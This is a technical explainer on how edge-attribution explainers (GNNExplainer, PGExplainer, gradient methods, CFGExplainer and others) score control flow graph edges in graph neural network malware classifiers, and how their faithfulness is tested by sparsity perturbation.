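# Faithfulness of edge attributions in graph neural network malware classifiers

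## What does a malware classifier read in a control flow graph, and what is an edge attribution?

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, locking files for ransom, spying, or spreading to other machines. Antivirus tools have traditionally recognised it by signatures, which are known patterns in the file, but signatures fail on samples that are new or slightly altered. Machine-learning detectors instead learn from programs labelled malicious or benign. Some of them classify a program's control flow graph (CFG), whose nodes are short stretches of code and whose directed edges are the possible transfers of control between them. They use a graph neural network (GNN), which updates each node's vector from its neighbours' vectors and then pools the node vectors into one prediction.

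The network outputs a classification with no explanation. Researchers therefore run a second procedure, called an explainer, on the trained network. The explainer gives each edge of the graph a number meant to measure how much that edge mattered to the classification. These numbers are faithful if they reflect what the network computes. Judging whether they do requires some knowledge of the network's input, because an edge in that input is not quite the same as an edge in an analyst's picture of the program.

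### From assembly to a graph

The ten lines of x86 assembly below decode 64 bytes of hidden code and then run them.

```
        mov   esi, buffer        ; block A
        mov   ecx, 64
next:   cmp   ecx, 0             ; block B
        je    done
        xor   byte [esi], 55h    ; block C
        inc   esi
        dec   ecx
        jmp   next
done:   mov   eax, buffer        ; block D
        call  eax
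```

A basic block is a run of instructions with one entry point and one exit point. The label `next` starts a block because a jump lands there, and `je` ends it because control can leave in two directions. Splitting the code at every such point gives the four blocks A to D.

*CFGExplainer* (Herath, Wakodikar and colleagues, 2022), an early study of explanations for GNN malware classifiers, draws an edge from one block to another if the first block's last instruction falls through to the second, or if a jump or call in the first leads there. The fragment therefore has four edges. A falls through to B, B falls through to C as long as bytes remain, C jumps back to B, and B jumps to D when the counter reaches zero. *CFGExplainer* stores the graph in a matrix, with 1 for a fall-through or a jump and 2 for a call.

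The call in D targets the buffer, which holds scrambled bytes until the loop has finished. A disassembler that reads the file without running it finds no sensible code there, so a static CFG stops at D. A tool that traces the program as it runs can find the decoded code, add it as a fifth block, E, and draw the call edge from D to E. Malware authors routinely hide code this way. The survey *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) reports that static analysis needs few resources but struggles with packed and obfuscated code, while dynamic analysis handles both better but needs more resources and has limited coverage.

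The word "dynamic" needs some care in this literature. A later paper, *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2026), defines a dynamic CFG as one produced by monitoring a program at runtime. Its own graphs come from angr, a binary-analysis library that combines symbolic execution with constraint solving. Symbolic execution interprets the code with symbols in place of concrete inputs, and the solver works out which branches some input could reach. An edge in such a graph is therefore a transfer that the analysis found possible, not necessarily one that was observed in a run.

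### From blocks to vectors

A GNN needs numbers on every node. Herath and colleagues use twelve per block. Ten are counts over the code: numeric constants, string constants, data declarations, total instructions, and six kinds of instruction such as calls, comparisons and moves. The other two describe node structure. They are the block's degree (its number of outgoing connections) and its number of instructions, which repeats one of the first ten. Block C has one numeric constant, one transfer instruction, no calls, no comparisons and four instructions in all. An analyst can read these features, but they are coarse. Swapping the registers in `inc esi` and `dec ecx` would break the loop but leave all twelve numbers unchanged.

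Later work encodes the instructions themselves. In *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025), Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues split each instruction into its machine-code fields and encode them as 438 values: 256 for the opcode, which names the operation; 64 each for an address offset and a constant; 20 each for two addressing bytes; nine for prefixes; and five flags for the fields that an instruction may lack. (The 2026 paper uses 439, with one more for the prefix.) An aggregation step, such as an average or a maximum, merges the instructions of a block into one vector, and an autoencoder compresses that vector to 64 numbers. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress a vector through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it; only the compressing half is used after training. The 64 numbers carry much more information about the operations than twelve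 counts do, but none of them has a name that an analyst would recognise.

Aggregation also limits how detailed an explanation can be. In *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks*, Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026) represent a block by the sum of its instruction encodings. They point out that importance cannot be traced back from this sum to a single instruction. An explanation on a CFG can identify block C, or an edge that touches it, but not the `xor` inside. They therefore propose a larger graph with one node per instruction.

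### Message passing, pooling and the verdict

In one message-passing layer every block collects the vectors of its neighbours, combines them with its own and computes a new vector from the mixture. The classifiers in both the 2022 study and the 2025 consistency study use the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. Its update for block $i$ adds a share of the block's own vector to a share of each neighbour's:

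$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\left(W\left[\frac{x_i}{d_i} + \sum_{j \sim i} \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_i\,d_j}}\right]\right).$$

$x_i$ and $x_j$ are the blocks' vectors from the previous layer (in the first layer, their feature vectors), and the sum runs over the neighbours $j$ of block $i$. $W$ is a weight matrix learned in training. Each layer has its own $W$, which all blocks share. $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinearity, usually one that sets negative values to zero. The degrees $d_i$ and $d_j$ count each block's connections, including one to itself.

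Dividing by the degrees, called degree normalization, keeps the numbers in range, but it also makes the amount that passes along an edge depend on how many other edges meet at its ends. In the four-block graph, if we ignore the direction of the edges as Kipf and Welling's rule does, block B is connected to A, C and D. Counting self-connections, B has degree 4 and the other three blocks have degree 2. B's new vector therefore takes its own old vector with weight 1/4 and each neighbour's with weight 1/√8, about 0.35. If a dynamic tool then recovers the hidden block E, D gains an edge and its degree rises to 3. The weight between B and D drops to 1/√12, about 0.29, although the jump from B to D is unchanged. This dependence on other edges matters a great deal when a test deletes edges.

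CFG edges are directed, but the formula in the consistency study sums over "neighboring nodes" and does not specify whether messages can travel against the flow of control. If they cannot, no information from D can reach B.

After three layers, the depth of both classifiers, a block's vector can hold information from blocks up to three edges away. A pooling step, also called a readout, then merges all the block vectors into one vector $h_G$ for the whole program, by a mean, a sum, a maximum or something more elaborate. The last stage is an ordinary classifier:

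$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c h_G + b_c),$$

where $W_c$ and $b_c$ are learned and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, for instance for "benign" and "malicious". Herath and colleagues proceed a little differently. They pad every graph with empty nodes to 7,352, the size of the largest in their data, and feed all the node vectors to a dense layer that chooses among eleven malware families and a benign class.

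An edge in this network is a route by which one node's vector is mixed into another's. The GCN formula has no term for whether a transfer is a jump or a fall-through, and the matrix in the 2022 study distinguishes calls but no other type of transfer. If the edge from C to B matters, it does so by mixing C's vector into B's and by changing the degrees. The claim that the network detected the loop needs separate evidence.

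### What an explainer adds

Analysts want explanations mostly because of the scale of the work. The AV-TEST Institute counts over 360,000 new malware samples a day, a figure cited in the survey by Shokouhinejad and colleagues, and a single sample can be very large. In the data of the 2026 mixture-of-experts study, the 122 malicious programs from the BODMAS collection average 63,226 blocks and 66,034 edges. The 390 from the PMML collection average 14,247 blocks, and the benign programs average 9,059. At ten seconds a block, reading one average BODMAS graph would take about 176 hours. Herath and colleagues want their explainer to let an analyst focus on a few blocks and examine them in a disassembler such as IDA Pro or Ghidra. Shokouhinejad and colleagues add, in the mixture-of-experts paper, that analysts need to validate alerts, decide which to investigate first and document their findings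 with reasons they can defend. Explanations can also help check the classifier itself, by exposing a verdict that rests on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset without being the behaviour of interest.

Most explainers in this field are post-hoc, meaning they analyze a trained model without changing it. Higgins and colleagues contrast them with self-interpretable designs, which build the selection of an important subgraph into the network. An edge attribution is the number an explainer assigns to one edge of an input graph as its importance to the model's prediction. Some explainers compute this number from gradients and others learn a mask over the edges, but the output has the same form.

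Suppose an explainer gives the fragment's four edges these scores: C to B 0.9, B to C 0.7, B to D 0.3, and A to B 0.1. The ranking has no cutoff between important and unimportant edges, so the user sets a budget, the fraction of edges to keep. At a budget of one half, the explanation subgraph consists of the two loop edges and the blocks they join, B and C. The rest graph is what remains of the input after those two edges are removed, which here means the edges from A to B and from B to D. Each edge belongs to only one of the two graphs, but block B and the code inside it belong to both. Herath and colleagues rank nodes instead, so their split divides the blocks rather than the edges.

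The kept fraction is the share of the original edges that the explanation subgraph contains, 50% in the example. For an average BODMAS graph, a kept fraction of 5% still means about 3,300 edges, which is a lot to read for an explanation.

Sparsity should be the mirror image of this number. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), an experimental survey, defines it on edges as

$$\mathrm{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{m}{M},$$

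with $m$ edges in the explanation subgraph and $M$ in the whole graph, so that a smaller explanation is a sparser one. An earlier taxonomic survey with the same main title, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), prints an equivalent formula averaged over graphs, yet the sentence that introduces it describes the fraction of features *selected*, which is the opposite quantity. Malware papers have inherited the muddle. On the charts in the consistency study, Shokouhinejad and colleagues define sparsity as the percentage of edges retained and let it run from 5% to 95%. Their "5% sparsity" is a kept fraction of 5%, and by the surveys' formula a sparsity of 95%. Anyone who compares curves across papers without converting them will read a tiny explanation as a nearly complete graph.

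### Faithful, plausible, correct

People often confuse three questions about an explanation: whether it reflects what the model computes, whether it looks right to an expert, and whether the model classifies the program correctly.

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions of faithfulness and plausibility, which were written for language models but also apply to graph classifiers. Faithfulness is how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Their second paper of that year, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also separates plausibility from the model's correctness. An interpretation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct. Camburu, in a definition quoted in *Benchmarking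 Faithfulness* (2023), warns against mistaking a faithful explanation for a sound argument about the task itself.

The decoding loop shows that an explanation's plausibility, its faithfulness and the correctness of the classification are separate matters. Suppose the classifier calls the program malicious and the explainer highlights the edges between B and C. An analyst will probably find this plausible, since XOR decoding is a familiar trick, but the explanation is unfaithful if the network's output depended on the size of the graph and would have been the same without the loop. Suppose instead that the explainer highlights start-up code that one compiler inserts into every program it builds, and that most of the malware in the training data comes from that compiler. The analyst sees nothing of interest, yet the explanation may be faithful and reveal a bad classifier. An explanation can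 also be both plausible and faithful when the classification is wrong, as when the program is a legitimate game that unpacks its copy protection with the same loop and the network relies on that loop. The GCN in the consistency study reached an accuracy of 94.74%, so it misclassified about one program in nineteen, and even a faithful explanation of one of those results would explain a mistake.

Evidence that an explanation is plausible is easily mistaken for evidence that it is faithful. Herath and colleagues examined 11 to 15 samples from each malware family by hand and found known tricks, including XOR obfuscation, in the top 20% of blocks that their explainer selected. This supports the plausibility of the explanations but doesn't show whether the classifier used those blocks. Even judging plausibility requires some context because, as they note, ordinary code often uses XOR to set a register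 to zero.

Jacovi and Goldberg call conflating plausibility with faithfulness dangerous and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case. This seems largely right for malware. An analyst will keep looking if the explanation is nonsense, but has every reason to close the ticket if it shows a familiar decoding loop. For GNNs, the 2020 survey says that an explanation should identify what is important to the model, not to humans, so its evaluation has to start from the model's behaviour.

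## How do explainers give each edge a score?

The four scores on the decoding loop in the last section were hypothetical. A real explainer computes them from the trained network, and most explainers begin by giving every edge a mask value, a number that multiplies the message passing along that edge. In the GCN update, the mask value $m_{ij}$ sits in front of what block $i$ receives from its neighbour $j$:

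$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\left(W\left[\frac{x_i}{d_i} + \sum_{j \sim i} m_{ij}\,\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_i\,d_j}}\right]\right).$$

Each mask value multiplies the message sent along an edge. When every value is 1, the network's computation is unchanged. A value of 0 removes the message, and values in between weaken it. Removing a message is not quite the same as deleting the edge, which would also change the degrees. Because a mask value can vary continuously, it has a gradient, unlike an edge that is either present or absent.

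### GNNExplainer: a mask fitted to one graph

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for the small subgraph $S$, node features included, that carries the most information about the network's prediction $Y$. They measure this with mutual information:

$$I(Y; S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid S).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trained network does not change, so $H(Y)$ is constant, and the best subgraph is the one that gives the least uncertain prediction when it is the network's only input. Trying every subgraph is infeasible because a graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ subsets of edges, a number with almost 20,000 digits for the average BODMAS program.

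So Ying and colleagues approximate. They allow fractional edges, treat each edge as an independent coin flip, and evaluate the network once on the average graph instead of averaging over many random ones. That last step is only sound if the objective is convex. They concede that it isn't for a neural network, and report that the results are often good anyway. Finally they replace the entropy with a cross-entropy for one chosen class $y$. With the two penalties that they recommend, the quantity to minimize is

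$$-\log P(y \mid m) + \lambda_1 \sum m_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum H(m_{ij}), \qquad m_{ij} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\omega_{ij}).$$

The sigmoid keeps each mask value between 0 and 1 while the explainer adjusts the underlying number $\omega_{ij}$. The first penalty grows with the total size of the mask. The second is largest when a mask value is 0.5, so it pushes values towards 0 or 1.

On the four-block program, GNNExplainer starts from a random mask, runs the network, computes this loss and its gradient, adjusts each $\omega_{ij}$ slightly, and repeats. The size penalty lowers the mask value of the edge from A to B if weakening that edge doesn't make "malicious" less likely. If weakening the edge from C to B does make it less likely, the first term keeps that edge's mask value from falling. The final mask values are the scores.

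The choice of $y$ affects how the mask should be read. Ying and colleagues use the predicted class to explain the model's prediction, and the true class to find how the model could be made to predict that class. In the consistency study, Shokouhinejad and colleagues introduce the loss as a comparison with the true label but define $y$ in their formula as the predicted label. The two labels agree for most programs. But when the classifier has passed a malicious sample as benign, using the true label would produce a mask of the edges that best support "malicious", which an analyst could easily mistake for the edges the classifier relied on.

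The loss also falls as the prediction on the masked graph becomes more certain, even if that prediction moves away from the original output. If the full graph gives "malicious" a probability of 0.8 and the explainer can reach 0.99 by suppressing edges that push the prediction towards "benign", its loss falls. Those edges then score near zero even though the network used them.

GNNExplainer runs a separate optimization for each program. In experiments by Herath and colleagues, it took 42.8 minutes on average to explain one program. Part of that time may be due to the mask, which they describe as a full matrix with a row and a column for every node. At their padded size of 7,352 nodes, the mask has about 54 million entries, although the graphs have at most 13,576 edges.

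### PGExplainer: a network that predicts the mask

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, object that this procedure is slow and that nothing learned on one graph helps with the next. Their PGExplainer trains a small network once, on many graphs, to predict masks. For an edge from $i$ to $j$ it reads the final-layer vectors that the GNN has computed for the two ends:

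$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i; z_j]).$$

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network. The semicolon means that the two vectors are joined end to end. Their order matters, so the edge from B to C can get a different score from the edge from C to B.

During training the explainer doesn't use $\omega_{ij}$ directly. It draws a random mask value from it:

$$m_{ij} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1).$$

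The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the mask values are to 0 or 1. For an edge with $\omega_{ij} = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, a draw of $\epsilon = 0.5$ gives a mask value of 0.88 and a draw of 0.1 gives 0.45. With $\tau = 0.1$, the same draws give almost exactly 1 and about 0.12. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the mask value approaches 1 with probability 0.88 and 0 otherwise. The formula approximates this binary choice but stays differentiable, so the MLP can be trained using gradients of the loss.

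That loss is again a cross-entropy, summed over the training graphs and over $K$ random masks for each:

$$-\sum_{\text{graphs}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{c} P(c \mid G)\,\log P(c \mid G, m^{(k)}).$$

The first term in the PGExplainer loss compares the masked prediction with all the class probabilities of the original, rather than with a single label. If the original output is 0.8, the target is also 0.8, and pushing the masked output to 0.99 does not reduce the loss. But this term cannot rank edges by itself, because a mask of all ones reproduces the original prediction. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists a second term, an $\ell_1$ penalty that favours sparse masks, and only this penalty forces a choice between edges.

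After training, the explainer ranks the edges of a new program by $\omega_{ij}$ without running the masked graph through the classifier. This makes it fast. Herath and colleagues measured 6.4 minutes per graph, after 2 hours and 46 minutes of training. However, each score is a prediction of what a good mask would look like, learned from other programs, and the procedure doesn't check whether that prediction holds for a sample from a new malware family.

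The MLP's input also limits the scores, because two edges that join blocks with identical final vectors must get the same score. A compiler may well place the same decoding loop in ten parts of a program. If the surroundings of each copy also match, PGExplainer must score all ten the same way, even if the classifier's prediction depends on only one.

### Gradients taken on the mask

The gradient methods leave the mask at 1 and measure how sensitive the output is to it. Shokouhinejad and colleagues use Captum, a library of attribution methods, to run three of these methods on their control flow graphs.

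Saliency is the simplest. With $f$ as the output for the class under study, the score of an edge is the size of $\partial f / \partial m_{ij}$ when all mask values equal 1. For the GCN, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial m_{ij}} = \sum_{l} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i^{(l)}}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{W^{(l)} x_j^{(l-1)}}{\sqrt{d_i\,d_j}},$$

where $a_i^{(l)}$ is the quantity that enters the nonlinearity for block $i$ in layer $l$. An edge scores high if it delivers a large message to a block whose vector the output depends on. The sum runs over layers because the same mask value multiplies the edge's message in each of them, so one number covers three rounds of message passing. The formula holds the degrees fixed. And because saliency keeps only the size of the gradient, an edge that pushes the program towards "benign" can rank as high as one that pushes it towards "malicious".

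Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient travels back through the network. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, sets negative inputs to zero, and ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient through it wherever the input was positive. The guided version also requires the gradient itself to be positive and drops it otherwise. The idea is to show what speaks for the class. The cost is that the result no longer measures the output's response. Suppose an edge feeds two hidden units with opposite effects on the output:

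$$f(m) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3m) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3m).$$

The output is 0 for every $m$, so the edge has no effect. Guided backpropagation discards the negative branch and gives the edge a score of 3.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, here a mask of all zeros, and averages the gradient along the straight path up to the full mask:

$$IG_{ij} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial m_{ij}}(\alpha, \alpha, \dots, \alpha)\, d\alpha.$$

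In practice, a program averages the gradient over a number of steps along the path. The scores add up to $f(\text{all edges}) - f(\text{no edges})$. Shokouhinejad and colleagues also cite the method's implementation invariance, meaning that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. Guided backpropagation lacks this property, because it scores the cancelling function above differently from a constant zero, although the two functions are identical. The drawback of integrated gradients is that most of the path runs through graphs with every edge at partial strength, and the network was never trained on such graphs.

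Ying and colleagues argued that gradients are unsuitable for graphs because they saturate and because, on discrete inputs such as an adjacency matrix, they can be very large but only over very small intervals. In the consistency study on malware, however, all three gradient methods ranked above GNNExplainer, although the tests behind that ranking need scrutiny themselves.

### Two edges that do the same job

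Saturation is easy to see with two edges. Suppose each brings the network the same piece of evidence and one of them is enough, so that the output is

$$f = \min(1,\; m_1 + m_2),$$

with both mask values at 1. The sum is 2, well past the point where the output stops rising. A small change in either mask value does nothing, so both gradients are 0. Deleting the first edge leaves $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, and deleting the second does the same. Deleting both leaves 0, and the prediction is gone.

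Along the path of integrated gradients, both mask values equal $\alpha$ and the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient for each edge is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half and 0 afterwards. Each edge's score is the average of this gradient, 0.5, so the two scores add up to the full output of 1.

GNNExplainer differs again, giving either edge a score of 1 and the other 0, depending on the random starting values. If we read $f$ as the probability of the class, the explainer's loss before the entropy penalty is $-\log \min(1, m_1 + m_2) + \lambda_1(m_1 + m_2)$. As long as $\lambda_1$ is below 1, this loss falls until the mask values add up to 1 and rises after that. Every split of that total gives the same loss, but the entropy penalty is lowest when one value is 1 and the other is 0.

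| Procedure | Scores of the two edges |
|---|---|
| Saliency | 0 and 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 and 0 |
| Deleting one edge at a time | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients from a mask of zeros | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| GNNExplainer with both penalties | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 |

All of these results are computed correctly. The output doesn't react to a small change in either edge, and one edge is enough. The results mislead when someone reads every number as "importance". An analyst who reads the zeros that way will wrongly conclude that the network ignores both edges, and one who runs GNNExplainer twice may get two different explanations that are equally good by the method's own standard.

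This kind of redundancy is not unusual in compiled code, where the same routine or idiom can appear many times. Saturation in the final softmax matters less because, with two classes, it shrinks every edge's gradient by the same factor and so doesn't change the ranking.

### SubgraphX and CFGExplainer

Studies often compare edge explainers with two methods that do not score edges. One of them, SubgraphX, searches for a whole subgraph. Herath and colleagues describe a search that starts from the full graph and builds a tree in which each step down prunes nodes. SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising branches more often than others. It judges each candidate by computing a Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a gain among players. Here the players are parts of the graph and the gain is the GNN's prediction. A part's value is the change in the prediction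 when it joins a group of other parts, averaged over all the groups it could join.

Scoring a subgraph as a whole handles redundancy better than a list of edge scores can. In the two-edge example, each edge alone has a Shapley value of 0.5, but a subgraph that contains both, treated as one player, has a value of 1. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* describes SubgraphX as inapplicable to large graphs because its search trees grow exponentially. Herath and colleagues ran it on graphs far smaller than the average BODMAS program, and each explanation took 127.8 minutes.

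CFGExplainer, their own method, scores blocks. It takes the 128-number vector that the GNN has computed for each block and feeds it to a small scoring network, which returns a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies the block's vector by that number and passes all the weighted vectors to a second network, a surrogate classifier, which tries to name the malware family. The two networks train together on the loss

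$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g=1}^{n} \log Y_g[C_g],$$

where $C_g$ is the family that the GNN predicted for program $g$ and $Y_g[C_g]$ is the probability that the surrogate gives it. If a block's vector helps the surrogate, training should raise its score.

To explain a program, CFGExplainer scores all the blocks, cuts the lowest-scoring 10% (or another percentage the user chooses), recomputes the vectors on the reduced graph, and repeats. It then ranks the blocks in reverse order of removal. The published algorithm cuts a block by setting its edges to zero in the adjacency matrix but leaves its features in place. CFGExplainer took 3.9 minutes per graph and was the fastest of the four explainers in that study.

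The scores reflect what helps the surrogate, which may differ from what the GNN uses, because the GNN's own classification layer only supplies the labels. For example, blocks P and Q might both carry a sign of the Bagle family in their vectors, while the GNN's classifier uses only the one in P. A surrogate that uses only the one in Q can reproduce every label with an equally low loss, and Q then gets the high score even though the GNN's classifier doesn't use it. The loss also has no penalty on size, so nothing lowers the score of a block that the surrogate doesn't need.

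Herath and colleagues write that they trained a new classifier because reusing the GNN's own would let training change the GNN's internal weights, and with them the block vectors. This reason isn't convincing, because gradients can pass through a network while its weights are held fixed, as they do in GNNExplainer. They also say that their scores capture importance "to the classification task", which is accurate, but importance to the task is not the same as importance to the GNN's own classifier.

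The method has two strengths. Its vectors and labels both come from the GNN, so information that the GNN's layers have discarded cannot contribute to a score. The selected subgraphs are also tested on the original GNN, which checks the final result against the model. However, the scores show only which blocks hold usable information in the GNN's internal representation, not whether the GNN uses that information. The method could have tested this, since it has direct access to the classifier.

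### Merging scores from two explainers

Shokouhinejad and colleagues propose RankFusion, which merges the edge scores of two explainers. It converts each explainer's scores to ranks and compares the two ranks of every edge. If they differ by less than a threshold, set as a percentage of the number of edges, the edge gets the larger rank. If they differ by more, it gets the rank from whichever explainer was more accurate at that budget, measured by how well the GCN classifies programs when given only the edges that the explainer selected.

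Suppose a graph has 100 edges and the threshold is 10%. The most important edge presumably has rank 100, since the algorithm keeps the edges with the highest merged values. If integrated gradients ranks an edge at 95 and guided backpropagation ranks it at 90, its merged value is 95. If the ranks are 95 and 40, the merged value is 95 if integrated gradients has the better accuracy and 40 otherwise.

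Ranks discard magnitude, so an edge with half of the total attribution may sit one place above an edge with almost none. The merged rank can also change with the budget, because one explainer may be more accurate at 5% and the other at 20%. A larger explanation may then omit edges that a smaller one included. A more serious problem is that the merged rank doesn't measure what either explainer measures. Integrated gradients takes the difference in the model's output between the full graph and an edgeless one and divides it among the edges, while guided backpropagation follows positive paths at the full graph. The tie-breaking rule also selects for accuracy, the same measure the study uses to evaluate RankFusion.

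### Routing-aware scores for a mixture of experts

Merging has a stronger rationale when the classifier itself combines several predictors. In the mixture-of-experts paper, Shokouhinejad and colleagues use six predictors, or experts, which share the same block vectors but summarize them differently: by mean, standard deviation or maximum, with or without extra weight for blocks that have many connections. A router reads all six summaries and gives each expert a weight, called a gate. In the main version it keeps the two largest gates, rescales them to add up to 1 and sets the others to zero. With $o_e$ as the output of expert $e$ and $\alpha_e$ as its gate, the model computes

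$$\hat{y} = \sum_e \alpha_e\, o_e.$$

The explanation follows the same pattern. An explainer scores each edge $j$ separately for each selected expert, and the gates weight the results:

$$\beta_j = \sum_e \alpha_e\, \beta_{e,j}.$$

Shokouhinejad and colleagues hold that this keeps the explanation aligned with the model's actual combination of experts. It does so only in part. The router works from the same graph as the experts, so an edge can change the gates as well as the outputs. Differentiating the model's output with the product rule gives two terms:

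$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial m_j} = \sum_e \alpha_e \frac{\partial o_e}{\partial m_j} + \sum_e o_e \frac{\partial \alpha_e}{\partial m_j}.$$

If the expert scores are gradients, $\beta_j$ is the first term. The second, the edge's effect on the gates, is missing.

The missing term can account for an edge's entire effect on the output. Suppose positive outputs mean "malicious", and one expert returns 3 and another −1 whether or not a certain edge is present. With the edge, the router gives them gates of 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is 2.6. Without it, the gates are 0.2 and 0.8, so the output is −0.2. Removing the edge changes the classification from malicious to benign, but the edge's routing-aware score is 0 because neither expert's output depends on it.

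With two experts, the missing term equals $(o_1 - o_2)\,\partial\alpha_1/\partial m_j$, because the gates always add up to 1. It is small when the experts agree or when the edge barely affects the router. It is exactly zero when the model weights all experts equally. When the model selects a single expert, that expert's gate is always 1, so its gradient is also zero. But deleting an edge may make the router switch to a different expert, and no gradient can capture that change. The paper does not measure the missing term on real malware, so its size there is unknown.

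The experiments use integrated gradients, which adds a second discrepancy. The gate values would change along the path from the empty mask to the full one, but the formula uses their final values throughout. The paper also allows an optional step that puts each expert's scores on a common scale. This makes the experts easier to compare, but it can give an expert that hardly depends on any edge as much influence as one that depends on edges heavily. Applying integrated gradients to the final output $\hat{y}$, including the router, would fix most of these problems, but not the jumps where the router switches experts.

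### What one score per existing edge leaves out

Even a perfect attribution method has to put its answer in the form of one number per edge, and some facts about a network don't fit. Joint effects are the clearest case. Compare three networks with two edges each:

- In the first, either edge is enough: $f = \min(1, m_1 + m_2)$.
- In the second, both are necessary: $f = m_1 m_2$.
- In the third, each contributes half: $f = (m_1 + m_2)/2$.

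Integrated gradients gives each of the two edges a score of 0.5 in all three networks. But deleting one edge leaves the output unchanged in the first network, eliminates it in the second and halves it in the third. The decoding loop may well be like the second network, since the edges from B to C and from C to B form a loop only together. Ying and colleagues gave the example of an edge that matters only when another path completes a cycle, and noted that a sum of individual contributions cannot represent this. Their optimization adjusts all the mask values together, so joint effects influence the result, but the output is still a list of scores for individual edges.

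Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, try to score groups of edges instead. In a graph of $n$ nodes, their method, SeeExplainer, picks the $\sqrt{n}$ nodes with the most connections and assigns every other node to one of them by breadth-first search. It then keeps splitting each group in two as long as the halves' densities, in edges per node, add up to more than the density of the whole. Next it removes each whole group, and each single edge between groups, and records how much the prediction drops. The explanation consists of the groups and edges whose drop exceeds the average drop from deleting one edge of the original graph.

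This solves the redundancy example if both edges fall into the same group. The average drop from a single deletion is 0 and the drop from removing the group is 1, so the method keeps the group. If the edges fall into different groups and each group contains nothing else useful, removing either group changes nothing and the method misses both edges. The grouping depends only on connections and density, not on the GNN, so whether the edges share a group is partly luck. The division rule also adds the densities of the parts instead of averaging them, which favours small groups. A chain of four blocks has a density of 3/4, but its two halves have densities of 1/2 each, which add up to 1, so the rule splits the chain. Long chains are likely to be common, since the average BODMAS graph has barely more than one edge per block.

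Chen and colleagues tested SeeExplainer on molecules, proteins and social networks, not on malware. Their largest graphs average 284 nodes, a tiny fraction of the size of an average BODMAS program. They scored explanations on a measure that combines the effect of removing the explanation with the effect of keeping only the explanation. On MUTAG, a set of molecules, the full explanation scored 64.2 with one of their two classifiers, compared with 16.1 without the edges between groups and 11.5 without the groups. The gap between 64.2 and the sum of the parts may reflect synergy, as they argue, but it may also arise because the full explanation is larger than either part. Differences in size also make it hard to compare SeeExplainer with other explainers. It sets the size of its own explanations, and its scores are nearly identical at every sparsity level, while the other explainers had to meet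 the size limit at each level.

Absent edges get no score, because a mask multiplies the entries of the adjacency matrix and the entry for an absent edge is zero. For example, the static graph of the decoding program lacks the call from D to the hidden block E. If the classifier labels the program benign because no path leads out of D, the label depends on that missing edge, but the explainer can only distribute credit among the four edges that are present. An explainer could search for edges whose addition would change the label, but on a control flow graph it would also have to ensure that a program could perform each added transfer.

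A GCN can also use the evidence inside the blocks, and it can classify a program without any edges because each block keeps a share of its own vector. Luo and colleagues left node features out of PGExplainer because they considered explaining them much the same problem as in other neural networks. GNNExplainer can learn a second mask over the feature dimensions alongside the edge mask. An analyst could read such a mask for the twelve counts in the study by Herath and colleagues, but would learn very little from one over 64 compressed numbers without names.

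Suppose the classifier gives a program a 0.95 probability of being malicious, and 0.94 when every edge is turned off. The integrated gradients scores for perhaps 66,000 edges then sum to 0.01. Adding them up would show how little the edges together change the prediction, but a ranking discards the size of the scores. The ranking still has a top 5%, and those edges may well include the decoding loop.

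## How does a sparsity perturbation test work?

A sparsity perturbation test checks a ranking of edges against the classifier. Researchers delete the top-ranked edges and run the classifier on what is left, then run it on only the top-ranked edges. They repeat both steps many times, varying how many edges count as top-ranked.

### The protocol

The test needs a trained classifier, an explainer and a set of programs. For each program, with $M$ edges in its graph $G$:

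1. Run the classifier on the whole graph and record its output.
2. Run the explainer once and rank the edges from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Choose a budget $b$, the kept fraction, starting at 5%.
4. Take the top $bM$ edges, rounded to a whole number, as the explanation subgraph $S$.
5. Remove the same edges from the original graph to get the rest graph $G \setminus S$.
6. Run the classifier, with its weights unchanged, on both graphs.
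7. Raise the budget and repeat from step 4 until it reaches 95%.

Averaging each measure over all programs at each budget then gives one curve per measure. Shokouhinejad and colleagues use budgets from 5% to 95% in both the consistency study and the mixture-of-experts paper. Steps of five percentage points over that range give 19 budgets and require 39 runs of the classifier per program.

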